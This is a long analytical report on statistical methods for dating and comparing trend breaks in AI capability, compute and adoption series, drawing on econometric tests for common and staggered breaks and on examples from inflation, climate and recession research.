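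Doubling times have kept falling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which means roughly tenfold growth a year. The sequence could come from several breaks or from one smooth acceleration. METR had added new, harder tasks by the time of the latest estimate, so that figure doesn't continue exactly the same series.

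The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, but the same tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. The best models passed through the two-to-30-minute range between March 2023 and October 2024, so the scale may have exaggerated the rise in 2024. The unevenness can't explain why the horizon then grew even faster, because each doubling is harder above that range. The acceleration looks real, but its date could be off by some months.

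Errors in the human times matter less for dating. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the log line up or down without changing its slope or the position of a bend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bend the line, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

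One surprising model is very weak evidence about whether the trend has changed, because the estimate of its horizon can be so imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

### Revisions to the ECI

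Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new results can change a model's ECI score even if nobody has retested that model, because Epoch fits all the scores together. Between the 2025 and September 2026 analyses, Meta's Llama 3-70B rose from 119.1 to 122.6 and OpenAI's o3-pro fell from 148.8 to 147.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stay at 130 and 150 because they anchor the scale.

A larger change came on 4 November 2026, when Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the underlying method, which comes from educational testing and estimates each AI model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the Bayesian version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

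The ECI also has a weakness at the top of its scale. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to how it handles perfect scores. In a logistic model, a score of 100% implies infinite capability, so the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement matters because the log-odds are 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. It most affects the strongest models, which are the ones that would show a new break.

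High benchmark scores give imprecise estimates of capability even when they are below 100%. In the toy model of *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. At 14 points a year, a 4-point margin equals more than three months of progress in either direction.

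*General capability*, a forum post, raises the more basic objection that the spacing of ECI points depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ. If a point above 130 represents less real progress than a point below it, part of the 2024 acceleration comes from the scale. METR's horizon is a useful second measure because it is measured in minutes of human work, although Fithian's results show that equal steps in the logarithm of minutes aren't equally hard either.

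### A possible second acceleration

The September 2026 trend can be used to check for a newer break. It predicted a record of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, just inside the top of that range. Even a score above the range should happen about one time in 20 if the old trend still holds, so this one is suggestive at best. The score also came days after the change of method, but the trend uses the old method. At the end of August, the record was 162.5, below the trend line's 165, so the same check would have hinted at a slowdown then.

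METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a larger change. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. That range describes the size of the speed-up but doesn't show when it began. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

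Public scores are consistent with a milder version of the claim. In the data behind Epoch AI's September trend, Anthropic's best model gained 12.9 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and 22.4 points a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. The best model from any company gained 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and 18.2 points a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.4 times as fast. Part of Anthropic's acceleration therefore came from catching up with its rivals. Both comparisons measure gains between chosen models, and neither tests for a break.

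### Adoption: fast growth without a dated break

Near-daily AI use has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Chatterji and colleagues measured growth in ChatGPT Enterprise. Neither increase is evidence of a break, because two readings give only one growth rate. An analyst needs at least three readings to see a change in the growth rate, and many more to distinguish that change from noise.

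The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI use every two weeks, which is frequent enough for a proper test. But it began asking only in September 2023, so, like WeirdML V2, it has about a year of data from before reasoning models. The results are also percentages, which need a different transformation. If the share of firms using AI rose from 5% to 10%, 19% and 33% in successive years, the yearly gains would suggest acceleration even though the falling growth rate would suggest a slowdown. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), the steps are about equal, as expected if AI use is spreading along an ordinary S-shaped curve.

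Revenue depends on both use and price. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, so revenue can understate growth in use. Chip supply can also limit use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, a break in token counts could only reflect the opening of new data centres.

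Productivity shows no upward break so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years. AI may still have an effect that hasn't appeared in the data, because a J-curve, in which measured gains lag adoption, could produce the same figure.

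### The order that the dates support

The estimated dates at which the two capability series sped up, April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for METR's time horizon, are too uncertain to show which came first. If the METR date is as uncertain as the ECI date, each has a margin of about 8.5 months. If their errors are also independent, the six-month gap between them has a margin of 8.5 × √2, or about 12 months. Both series could therefore have sped up at the same time, or METR's could have done so first. The release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 could explain both changes.

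The evidence loosely supports a surge in chip sales in 2023 followed by faster capabilities growth in 2024, with no dated break in adoption. Only the capabilities break rests on a statistical comparison of models with and without a break. The input and adoption figures have no formal break tests, so the order of the three groups is inferred from growth rates. The link from inputs to capabilities is also weak, because Epoch connects the 2024 acceleration with reasoning models, so the acceleration may have started with algorithms.

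The table also lists reporting delays, which are short for most series. Epoch's newsletter reported Claude Fable 5.2's score two days after the model's release. Detecting the ECI break took far longer. The study that dated it to April 2024 used data up to December 2025, 20 months later.

| Series | Change | Break date | 90% interval for the date | Reporting delay | Break test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
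| Cloud companies' capital spending | Faster growth by 2026, if projections hold | Not dated | None | About a month after each quarter | None |
| Computing power of chips sold (Josh You) | Slowdown to 2.5-fold a year after a surge | Around the start of 2024 | None | About five weeks after the quarter, for Broadcom | None |
| Training compute (Space War) | None identified; about 5.3-fold growth a year | Not dated | None | A year or more | None |
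| ECI, two lines that meet (Epoch AI) | 8.3 to 15.5 points a year | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 | Days | AIC, BIC and bootstrap |
| ECI, split by model type (Epoch AI) | 6 to 14 points a year, plus a jump of 4.7 | 12 September 2024, assumed | None | Days | Prediction contest; not a formal test |
| METR's time horizon (Epoch AI) | 40% faster | October 2024 | Not given | Up to four weeks, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Two-line fit |
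| WeirdML V2 (Epoch AI) | None found | None | None | Not given | Prediction contest; little early data |
| Possible second capabilities break (Mowshowitz, on METR's assessment) | About twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3) | After October 2025 | None | Not given | Not public in full |
| AI use by people and firms (Stewart; Chatterji and colleagues) | Fast growth, no break identified | Not dated | None | Two weeks to several months | None |
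| US output per hour | No upward break visible | None | None | One to two months after the quarter | None |

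## Testing whether the breaks share a date

The estimated breaks in the ECI and METR's time horizon are six months apart, well within the margin of error. But comparing two dates and their margins is a rough check because it ignores any noise the series share. Formal econometric tests fit all the series together, first with a shared break date and then with separate dates, and measure how much the separate dates improve the fit.

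### What a shared date assumes and gains

These tests grew out of work that assumed a common break. *Testing for and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* (Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock, 1998) models every series in a system as breaking once, at the same unknown date, and estimates that date from all the series together.

If the breaks do share a date, estimating it from all the series together makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a series has a noise standard deviation of 1 and its mean jumps by d. If the analyst puts the break m periods from its true date, m observations fall on the wrong side of it, and each lowers the log-likelihood by d²/2 on average. If three independent series jump by d on the same date, each period of error lowers their joint log-likelihood by 3d²/2 on average. For one series, the usual large-sample formula gives a 90% interval of about 7.7/d² periods on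 either side of the estimate. With d = 1, that is about eight periods on either side for one series and under three for three series.

The length of the series doesn't appear in this formula because observations far from a jump carry little information about its date. Waiting until 2030, for example, would barely improve the estimated date of a jump that happened in 2024. Li (2013), in *Inference methods for locally ordered and common breaks in multiple regressions*, credits Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock with showing that extra observations add little precision, while extra series with the same break can add a lot.

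The gain disappears if the dates differ. In a ten-period example, series A jumps from 0 to 2 after period 4, and series B makes the same jump after period 7. To keep the arithmetic short, the data contain no noise, but the analyst assumes a noise variance of 1. The table gives the squared errors for four possible common dates.

| Common break after period | Squared error, A | Squared error, B | Total |
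|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |

The best-fitting common date is A's date, and the dates between the two breaks fit worst. The analyst would report a break three periods too early for B, and nothing in the estimate would show the error. Jiang and Kurozumi (2021), in *A new test for common breaks in heterogeneous panel data models*, prove a general version of this result for large sets of series. When two groups break at different dates, the estimated common date falls between the two or very close to one of them.

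### Comparing one date with separate dates

Oka and Perron (2017), in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, knew of no earlier test of the common-date assumption, so they built one. Their statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood with separate dates − log-likelihood with one date).

In the ten-period example, allowing separate dates cuts the squared error from 6 to 0. With a noise variance of 1, the statistic is 6, so the data are exp(6/2), or about 20, times as probable with separate dates as with one shared date.

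That ratio doesn't prove the breaks are staggered, because separate dates always fit at least as well as a common one. The analyst can set them equal, and noise alone will usually make them fit better. The analyst therefore needs a critical value that the statistic would exceed only 5% of the time if the series did share a date. The critical value depends on the sizes of the breaks and the noise, so the analyst can't look it up in a printed table. Oka and Perron simulate it for each application and offer a faster approximate search, because the number of possible date combinations grows quickly.

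The test was tried on simulated pairs of series with 100 observations. In each pair, the first series jumps at observation 35 and the second at observation 50. Jump sizes are measured in standard deviations of the noise. The table shows how often the test correctly rejected a common date at the 5% level.

| Jump in first series | Jump in second series | Independent noise | Noise with correlation 0.5 |
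|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 23% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 55% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 93% | 98% |

When both jumps are small and the noise is independent between the two series, the test rejects a false hypothesis of a shared date no more often than a true one, so its result is uninformative. If only one jump is small, the test is still badly weakened. Correlated noise helps, because the noise in one series then predicts some of the noise in the other.

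In monthly data, the 15-period gap is close to the 14-month lag expected between capital spending and capabilities. So even with more than eight years of data, the test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting that two jumps of one standard deviation were staggered.

The false rejection rate was close to 5% when little noise carried over from one period to the next, but rose to about 10% when 80% of each deviation carried over and the jumps were small.

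### Three inflation series

Oka and Perron applied the test to US inflation in durable goods, nondurable goods and services, using quarterly data from 1984 to 2002. An earlier study had assumed that average inflation shifted in all three at the start of 1993. The test statistic was 9.015, above the critical value of 5.242, so Oka and Perron rejected the hypothesis that the three series shared a single break date.

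Pairwise tests rejected a shared break date for durables and nondurables (a statistic of 9.735 against a critical value of 3.473) and for durables and services (7.684 against 3.259). They did not reject one for nondurables and services (0.749 against 2.501). Nondurables and services broke in the first quarter of 1992, with a 95% interval from the third quarter of 1991 to the third quarter of 1992. Durables broke in the first quarter of 1995, with an interval from mid-1994 to the end of 1995.

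The first statistic should be at least 9.735, because requiring all three dates to match can't fit better than requiring only two. The fitting procedure probably stopped slightly short of the best fit. Both statistics are far above their critical values, so the conclusion doesn't change.

When Oka and Perron imposed one date on all three series, the estimate was the first quarter of 1992, which is the date for two of them. As in the ten-period example, the series with a different date didn't pull the estimate towards a compromise. Imposing a common date also distorted the estimated persistence of durables inflation. With the common date, 81% of a shock seemed to persist (measured by the sum of the coefficients on past inflation). When durables had its own date, the figure fell to 32%, because a missed shift no longer showed up as slow-moving noise.

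### Many series at once

Fitting every combination of dates becomes impractical with dozens of series, such as the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined. Jiang and Kurozumi's test avoids this because it requires only the common-date fit. The analyst estimates one date, then adds up the prediction errors for all the series from the start of the sample. If the date is right for every series, the running total fluctuates around zero. If the date is wrong for some series, their prediction errors between the true and estimated dates tend to have the same sign, and the total drifts away from zero.

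The test works well when two groups of series break far apart in time. In simulations at a 10% significance level, it rejected a common date at least 90% of the time when the gap was more than 30% of the sample. With gaps under 10% of the sample, the rate fell to 32.5%. For three years of monthly data, 10% of the sample is less than four months. The test also performs poorly when only a few series break at the second date.

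Jiang and Kurozumi assume that the noise is independent across series and that each series has many more observations than there are series. Benchmark noise is not independent, because one unusually strong model raises the scores on many benchmarks at once. Most adoption data would have too few observations per series.

The test can also reject when all series share two breaks, because its hypothesis is that they share only *one*. In Jiang and Kurozumi's study of mutual-fund returns from February 2005 to December 2011, the test rejected a single common date in nine of ten fund categories. It no longer did so on data from June 2008 onwards, and other estimates suggested that many funds shared several breaks. Similarly, if AI progress sped up in 2024 and again after October 2025, every series might break together both times, and the test would still reject. An analyst should therefore restrict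 the sample to a period that plausibly contains only one break per series.

### Breaks that are close but in a known order

Standard methods for dating several breaks assume that the breaks are far enough apart that the estimate of one doesn't affect the next. Qu and Perron (2007) introduced the term "locally ordered breaks" for breaks in different series that are close together and come in a known order. The analyst estimates these dates jointly and considers only combinations in that order. A chapter of Li's thesis, written with Pierre Perron, extends the method to series with trends, to more than two breaks and to changes in the size of the noise.

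Knowing the order of the breaks helps narrow down their dates. Li simulated two series of 200 observations that break at observations 80 and 95. Estimating each break separately gave 90% intervals of 74 to 87 and 90 to 100, while estimating them jointly gave 74 to 81 and 93 to 100. The joint intervals exclude the dates closest to the other break. They were slightly too narrow, since they contained the true dates 88% of the time in this set-up and 85% in the worst of seven. The published version, *Inference on locally ordered breaks in multiple regressions* (Li and Perron, 2017), reports that the method gives more reliable intervals than the standard one when the gap between breaks is about 10% of the sample.

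This method can't test the order of the breaks, because the analyst supplies it. If an analyst specifies that inputs broke before capabilities, the estimated dates will follow that order even if better algorithms raised capabilities first. The method can help date the breaks more precisely when other evidence has established their order.

### Trends that bend without jumping

The Oka–Perron test covers jumps. An analyst can turn a bend into a jump by testing monthly growth rates, as with the CUSUM. This works well if shocks to the series are permanent. If they fade, as the effect of a bad survey month does, using growth rates adds noise, and modeling the bend directly works better.

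Kim, Oka and colleagues (2017), in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, developed a test for the timing of bends in trend lines. They model each series as a straight line whose slope changes by c at the break, plus noise. The analyst fits the system twice, once with the lag between the breaks fixed and once with both dates free, and compares the likelihoods. The fixed lag can be zero, which gives a test for a common break, or any other number stated in advance.

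Bends are easier to handle than jumps because the errors in the estimated dates are roughly normal in large samples. If the noise doesn't carry over from one period to the next, the statistic for one lag therefore has an ordinary chi-squared distribution, with a 5% critical value of 3.84. A second version of the test uses the estimated dates directly:

W = (estimated lag − stated lag)² / (standard error of the estimated lag)².

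Suppose capabilities seem to break 10 months after inputs, with a standard error of four months. For a lag of zero, W = (10/4)² = 6.25, so the analyst rejects a common break. For the expected lag of 14 months, W = (−4/4)² = 1, so the analyst can't reject that lag. If the standard error were eight months, the two values would be about 1.6 and 0.25, and the analyst couldn't reject either lag.

The standard error of a single date follows from the theory of Kim and colleagues. For one bend, with n₁ observations before it and n₂ after, it is approximately

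(2σ/c) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Unlike the formula for a jump, this one does reward longer series, since more data pin down the two lines and so the point where they cross. But the shorter side sets a limit. With only 12 observations before the break, the standard error can't fall below 0.58σ/c however long the series continues afterwards.

### False rejections and the bootstrap

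Carry-over in the noise can make the simple version of this test useless. Kim and colleagues simulated pairs of series with 100 observations and a common break at the midpoint. The test should have rejected the common date 5% of the time. When the slope changed by 0.5 per period, it rejected 5% to 7% of the time without carry-over, and 33% to 52% of the time when 70% of each deviation carried over into the next period. Slow-moving noise can look like a bend in the wrong place, and the test counts each repeated deviation as new evidence. The version based on estimated dates includes a correction for carry-over, but it also rejected too often.

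The remedy is a bootstrap that reproduces the carry-over. The analyst first fits the series with the stated lag imposed and subtracts the fitted trend lines. The analyst then fits a small model of how each period's deviations depend on the previous period's, across all the series, and uses it to generate many sets of artificial noise. Adding the trend lines back to each set gives an artificial dataset on which to run the test. The p-value is the share of these datasets with a statistic at least as large as the one from the real data. In the simulations, this reduced the rate of false rejections of a common date to between 2% and 8%.

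The bootstrap reduced power only slightly there. When the true lag was zero, the likelihood version rejected a stated lag of five periods at least 94% of the time. But the bends were very large. A slope change of 0.5 per period moves a series five noise standard deviations away from its old trend within ten periods. The formula above gives a standard error of only 0.8 periods for the date of such a bend, so a five-period error is easy to detect. Analysts of AI trends should not expect similar power from smaller bends in shorter series.

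### Radiative forcing and temperature

Kim and colleagues used the test to compare global warming with radiative forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other physical drivers. They paired two forcing series with 11 temperature series over two periods, 1900 to 1992 and 1963 to 2014, chosen so that each would contain about one break.

In the earlier period, the estimated break in forcing fell between 1962 and 1966 in every pair, but the estimates for temperature ranged from 1905 to 1985. The 1985 estimate came from a global temperature series, 22 years after the estimated break in greenhouse-gas forcing. The simple test rejected a common date for this pair, with a p-value of 0.01, but the bootstrap p-value of 0.11 was too high to reject it. Across all the unadjusted temperature series, no bootstrap p-value from the likelihood test fell below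 0.06. The temperature data were so noisy that a single break date could have produced widely scattered estimates.

The researchers then removed the estimated influence of two natural climate cycles in the Atlantic region from the temperature series. The 1985 estimate moved to 1964, one year after the break in greenhouse-gas forcing, and the p-value rose to 0.72. The other temperature estimates for the period also moved closer together and now fell between 1954 and 1966.

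Kim and colleagues conclude that the breaks share a date. The failure to reject a 22-year gap is poor support for that, because it mostly shows how little the raw data could rule out. The dates' convergence after the adjustment is better evidence. Even with the bootstrap, though, the version of the test based on estimated dates still rejected a common break in six of the 44 pairs for the earlier period.

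In every pair, the estimated common break date was within a year of the date estimated from forcing alone. Forcing is much less noisy than temperature, so it largely determined the joint estimate. A joint date for AI capital spending and adoption would similarly be close to the date of whichever series had the sharper break relative to its noise.

### Whether the second series has broken at all

A test of the lag assumes that both series have broken. AI adoption has no dated break, so that assumption needs its own test, which Kim and colleagues provide. The analyst estimates the break in the first series, then compares two models of the second series, one with a straight trend and one with a trend that bends at the best-fitting date. The analyst computes the p-value with a bootstrap that accounts for the search over dates.

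A test that includes the first series can be more sensitive than a test of the second series alone. If the two share some of their noise, the first helps explain temporary movements in the second, which makes a bend easier to detect. For example, changes in the sun's output affect both forcing and temperature.

For 1900 to 1992, the test found a break in all 11 adjusted temperature series, whichever forcing series it used. The apparent slowdown in warming during the 1990s was harder to test, with only 52 annual observations. The test found a break at the 10% level in seven of the 11 series with greenhouse-gas forcing and in eight with total forcing. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 11 series overlap heavily and some are averages of others. Kim and colleagues also did not simulate this test's error rates because the computation was too demanding, so its reliability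 in small samples is unknown.

An analyst who has dated a break in AI capabilities could apply the same procedure to adoption. Searching only the window named in the plan, instead of the whole sample, would lower the critical value.

### Test zero and the expected lag

The expected lag needs the same test as a common date. Analysts often test only for a common date and mistake a failure to reject it for support. If there is evidence of a break in both series, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

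| Lag of zero | Expected lag | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Not rejected | Staggered breaks, consistent with the plan |
| Not rejected | Rejected | A common break fits and the planned lag does not |
| Not rejected | Not rejected | The data can't distinguish the two |
| Rejected | Rejected | A different lag, or a wrong model, such as one with too few breaks |

The analyst should report the third outcome as a result. Giving every lag that the test doesn't reject is more informative. In the example with an estimated lag of 10 months and a standard error of four months, those lags run from about two to 18 months.

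The plan also gives a range for the lag between capital spending and a released model. Adding up the earlier estimates for each link gives a shortest lag of three months, a central one of 14 and a longest of 44. The data contradict the plan only if they reject every lag in that range. Few datasets could distinguish a three-month lag from zero, so it would be hard to establish whether spending and capabilities broke at the same time or in very quick succession.

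### What short AI series can show

Suppose growth rises from threefold to fourfold a year, the readings scatter by about 10% around the trend, and the analyst has 18 monthly readings on each side of the break. The formula for a bend then gives a standard error of 2.8 months for the date of the break. For the lag between two such series with independent noise, the standard error is 3.9 months, so the true lag has to be about 11 months for the analyst to have an 80% chance of rejecting zero. The required lag rises to about 19 months if the readings are quarterly over the same three years, or if they are monthly but half of each deviation carries over into the next month. These are large-sample approximations, so they may be inaccurate for 12 quarterly readings.

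The result is similar for the ECI. The 90% interval for its break date implies a standard error of roughly five months, ignoring the interval's asymmetry. If an analyst could date a break in investment equally well, the standard error of the lag would be 7.3 months. If the true lag were 14 months, a test would then reject a lag of zero only about 48% of the time.

The six-month gap between the ECI and METR's time horizon is a clear case of the third outcome, if METR's date is as uncertain as the ECI's and the errors are independent. W is about 0.7 for both a lag of zero and a lag of 12 months. The test doesn't reject any lag in the range from METR's series breaking eight months before the ECI to breaking 20 months after it. Both series rely on many of the same models, so their errors are probably correlated, and a joint fit could narrow this range.

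The estimated date also depends on the shape of break the model allows. If the first reasoning models caused a jump in the ECI, a model that allows only a bend may date the break up to seven months early. Comparing that date with the break date of a series that bends without jumping could then show a lag that comes only from the choice of model. The analyst should repeat the test with a jump allowed.

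Filling the gaps between observations doesn't solve the shortage of data. Epoch AI's interpolated daily data, for example, turn a few record-setting models into hundreds of points. Each point is almost a copy of the one before, so the carry-over is close to 100%. A simple common-date test would treat the points as independent evidence and could reject a common date far too often. More frequent measurement helps only if each reading contains new information, as a fresh survey of businesses does.

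## Modelling how one series leads another

A test can rule out a lag, but an analyst who has seen a break in inputs also wants to estimate when capabilities and adoption will follow. Economists have built several models that do this, mostly to predict recessions, and they have far more history to learn from than AI analysts do. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Cyclical Indicators*, counts 15 US downturns between 1887 and 1937 alone.

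### Regression on past values

The simplest model is a distributed-lag regression, which explains one series by the current and past values of another:

yₜ = a + b₀xₜ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + … + bₖxₜ₋ₖ + eₜ.

Here x could be the monthly growth of training compute and y the monthly growth of a capability index, with e as noise. Each coefficient b is the effect of x on y after a given number of months. If no coefficient is negative, the average lag is the mean of the lags, each weighted by its coefficient.

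Suppose x affects y only after 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 months, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The average lag is 14 months. If the growth of x rises permanently by one percentage point, the growth of y rises by 0.1 points after 12 months, 0.3 after 13, 0.7 after 14, 0.9 after 15 and 1.0 after 16. A sharp break in x therefore produces a gradual one in y.

There is too little data to estimate the effect of every lag separately. Cloud companies' filings give 27 quarters of capital spending, and the longest planned lag from spending to a released model is 44 months, or about 15 quarters. A regression that covers every lag up to 15 quarters has 17 unknowns, including the constant. Only 12 quarters have a full 15 quarters of history before them, so the regression has no unique solution. Assuming that the coefficients form a smooth hump would cut the unknowns to about four, but the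 assumed shape would then largely determine the answer.

The model also assumes that the coefficients never change. If developers learn to build data centres faster, the old lags stop applying. Boldea and Hall (2025) review methods for finding changes in regression slopes, but these methods need data from before and after the change.

### Ordinary fluctuations can have a different lag

Most months contain no break, so a distributed-lag regression is fitted mainly to ordinary fluctuations. These can affect the later series after a different lag than breaks do, or have no visible effect on it. If one shipment of chips arrives a month early, the developer probably releases its next model on the same day it would have otherwise. But if shipments rise permanently, the developer can plan a larger training run and release a better model a year later. A regression on data full of early and late shipments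 might therefore find no link between chips and capabilities.

Hendry and Massmann (2006), in *Co-breaking*, show algebraically that the change in y that accompanies a change in z can differ in size depending on whether the change in z is lasting or one-off. In their example, a lasting change in the mean of z changes the mean of y by Υ times as much, while a one-off shock to z goes with a change in y of Γ times the shock, and Υ and Γ need not be equal. If Υ is 0.8 and Γ is 0.2, a lasting rise of 10 in z raises y by 8, but a one-off rise of 10 goes with a rise of only 2. Household spending may work like this, because people tend to spend more after a permanent pay rise than after a single bonus of the same size. In the numerical example, an analyst who estimated the factor from one-off shocks would expect a break in y only a quarter as large as the real one, and could easily miss it.

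How far one series leads another can also differ between ordinary fluctuations and turning points. *Measuring and Predicting Heterogeneous Recessions* (Çakmaklı, Paap and van Dijk, 2011) compared US industrial production with the leading index of the Conference Board, a business research group. The index combines series that tend to turn before the economy does. In ordinary fluctuations, the index and production moved partly together in the same month, with a correlation of 0.46 before 1984 and 0.26 afterwards. The previous month's index added almost nothing to the prediction of production (a coefficient of 0.059, with a standard deviation of 0.050). But when the economy went from expansion to recession, the index turned many months before production. The model includes only one month of ordinary lags, so it could have missed weaker links at longer lags.

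### One hidden regime, entered at different times

Çakmaklı and colleagues could separate the two kinds of lag because they used a Markov-switching model. In the basic version of this model, the economy is always in one of two regimes, expansion or recession, which the analyst can't observe directly. Growth fluctuates around a different average in each regime, and each regime has its own fixed probability of continuing for another month. If that probability is 0.97 for an expansion and 0.82 for a recession, expansions last an average of 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33 months, and recessions last an average of 1/(1 − 0.82), or between five and six months.

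Two series can share the same regimes but enter them at different times. Let s₁(t) be the regime of output in month t and s₂(t) the regime of the leading index. A model with one fixed lead of κ months sets

s₂(t) = s₁(t + κ),

so the leading index is already in the regime that output will enter κ months later. Paap, Segers and van Dijk (2007), in *Do Leading Indicators Lead Peaks More Than Troughs?*, allow one lead at peaks, when recessions begin, and another at troughs, when they end. In this sketch the leads are seven and three months. Each character is a month, and R marks a recession.

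```
output         ............RRRRRRRR........
leading index  .....RRRRRRRRRRRR...........
```

The recession lasts eight months in output and 12 in the leading index, because the index enters it seven months before output does and leaves it only three months before.

Paap and colleagues estimate the leads by Bayesian methods. Before looking at the data, they assign equal probability to every lead from −12 to +12 months. They then reweight each lead by how well it fits the data. For monthly industrial production from 1959 to 2004, the estimated lead averaged 7.3 months at peaks and 3.5 at troughs, with a 5% probability that the two leads were equal.

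With only one lead allowed, the estimate was 3.6 months. That is almost exactly the lead at troughs and well below 5.4 months, the midpoint between the leads at peaks and troughs. After the index turned, an analyst relying on this estimate would have expected a recession to begin in about half the time it actually took.

The lead also depends on what the index is compared with. *Do leading indicators lead peaks more than troughs?* (Paap, 2009), the published version of the study, compares the leading index with a broader index of current economic activity. The leading index led the broader index by nearly a year at peaks and by one quarter at troughs.

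The evidence for unequal leads depended heavily on assumptions about noise. In a model with constant noise, the data were about 2,200 times as probable with two leads as with one. US economic data became much less volatile around 1984, and when the model allowed for this, the ratio fell to nine. AI series could have the same problem if, for example, a benchmark index becomes less noisy as it adds tests.

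Paap and colleagues also checked whether allowing for unequal leads helps in real time. They ran the models on 200 successive monthly data releases from 1987 to 2004, using only the figures available at each date. They compared the results with the official recession dates from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which often announces them a year or more late.

For the 2001 recession, the model with two leads signalled the start in July 2001 and the end in May 2002, four and 14 months before the NBER announced them. The model with a single lead put the start seven months too early. For the 1990–91 recession, the two-lead model gave a steady signal of the start only in April 1991, around the time of the NBER's announcement, but it detected the end by July 1991, 17 months before the NBER announced it. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two recessions.

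### Lags that depend on the kind of change

Recessions also differ in severity, so Çakmaklı and colleagues added a third regime. Industrial production fell by about 0.5% a month in mild recessions and 2.4% a month in severe ones. The leading index led severe recessions by about 6.5 months and mild ones by about a year. The averages in their detailed results are slightly lower, at 6.2 and 10.8 months. The index led expansions by only two months.

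The difference between the leads for mild and severe recessions is about twice its standard deviation, if the errors in the two leads are independent. The estimate for severe recessions is based on only three episodes, in 1974–75, 1980 and 2008–09, and the index gave no early warning of the last one. The model assumes that every severe recession has the same lead, so the 1.7-month margin of error is probably too small.

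Leads also vary between periods and countries. Industrial production turned after the rest of the economy at most peaks from 1920 to 1937 but before it at most peaks from 1948 to 1981, according to Zarnowitz. In *Summary Measures of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators in Ten Countries*, Klein and Moore (1985) found that the leading index's median lead ranged from one month in the Netherlands to ten in the United Kingdom.

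The order of turning points was more stable than their spacing. Klein and Moore used median leads and lags to check whether the order seen in the United States held in nine other countries, and it did in 52 of 54 comparisons. But medians can hide many exceptions. In the Netherlands, the leading index turned before the index of current activity in only 53% of individual cases.

For AI, a lag averaged over different kinds of change may not fit any of them. A rise in spending on new buildings might take three years to affect capabilities, while a rise in spending on chips for existing buildings might take less than one. Slowdowns may also have different lags from accelerations. If companies stop ordering new data centres, the sites already under construction will still open, so capabilities could keep improving at their old pace for years. The plan should give a separate range of lags for each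 kind of change, and can treat the expected order of the changes as more certain than the expected length of the lags.

### Lagged combinations that have no break

Another way to model a lag is to look for a combination of the series that doesn't break even though each series does. Hendry and Massmann call this co-breaking. In intertemporal co-breaking, the breaks cancel only when the combination uses values from different dates. In this invented example, growth in x doubles in month 5 and growth in y doubles in month 8.

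| Months | x | x three months earlier | y | y − 0.5 × current x | y − 0.5 × x three months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5–7 | 4% | 2% | 1% | −1 | 0 |
| 8 onwards | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The combination that uses current values is off by one point for three months, while the lagged combination stays at zero. If the relationship is real, the analyst can use it as soon as x breaks in month 5 to forecast that growth in y will double in month 8.

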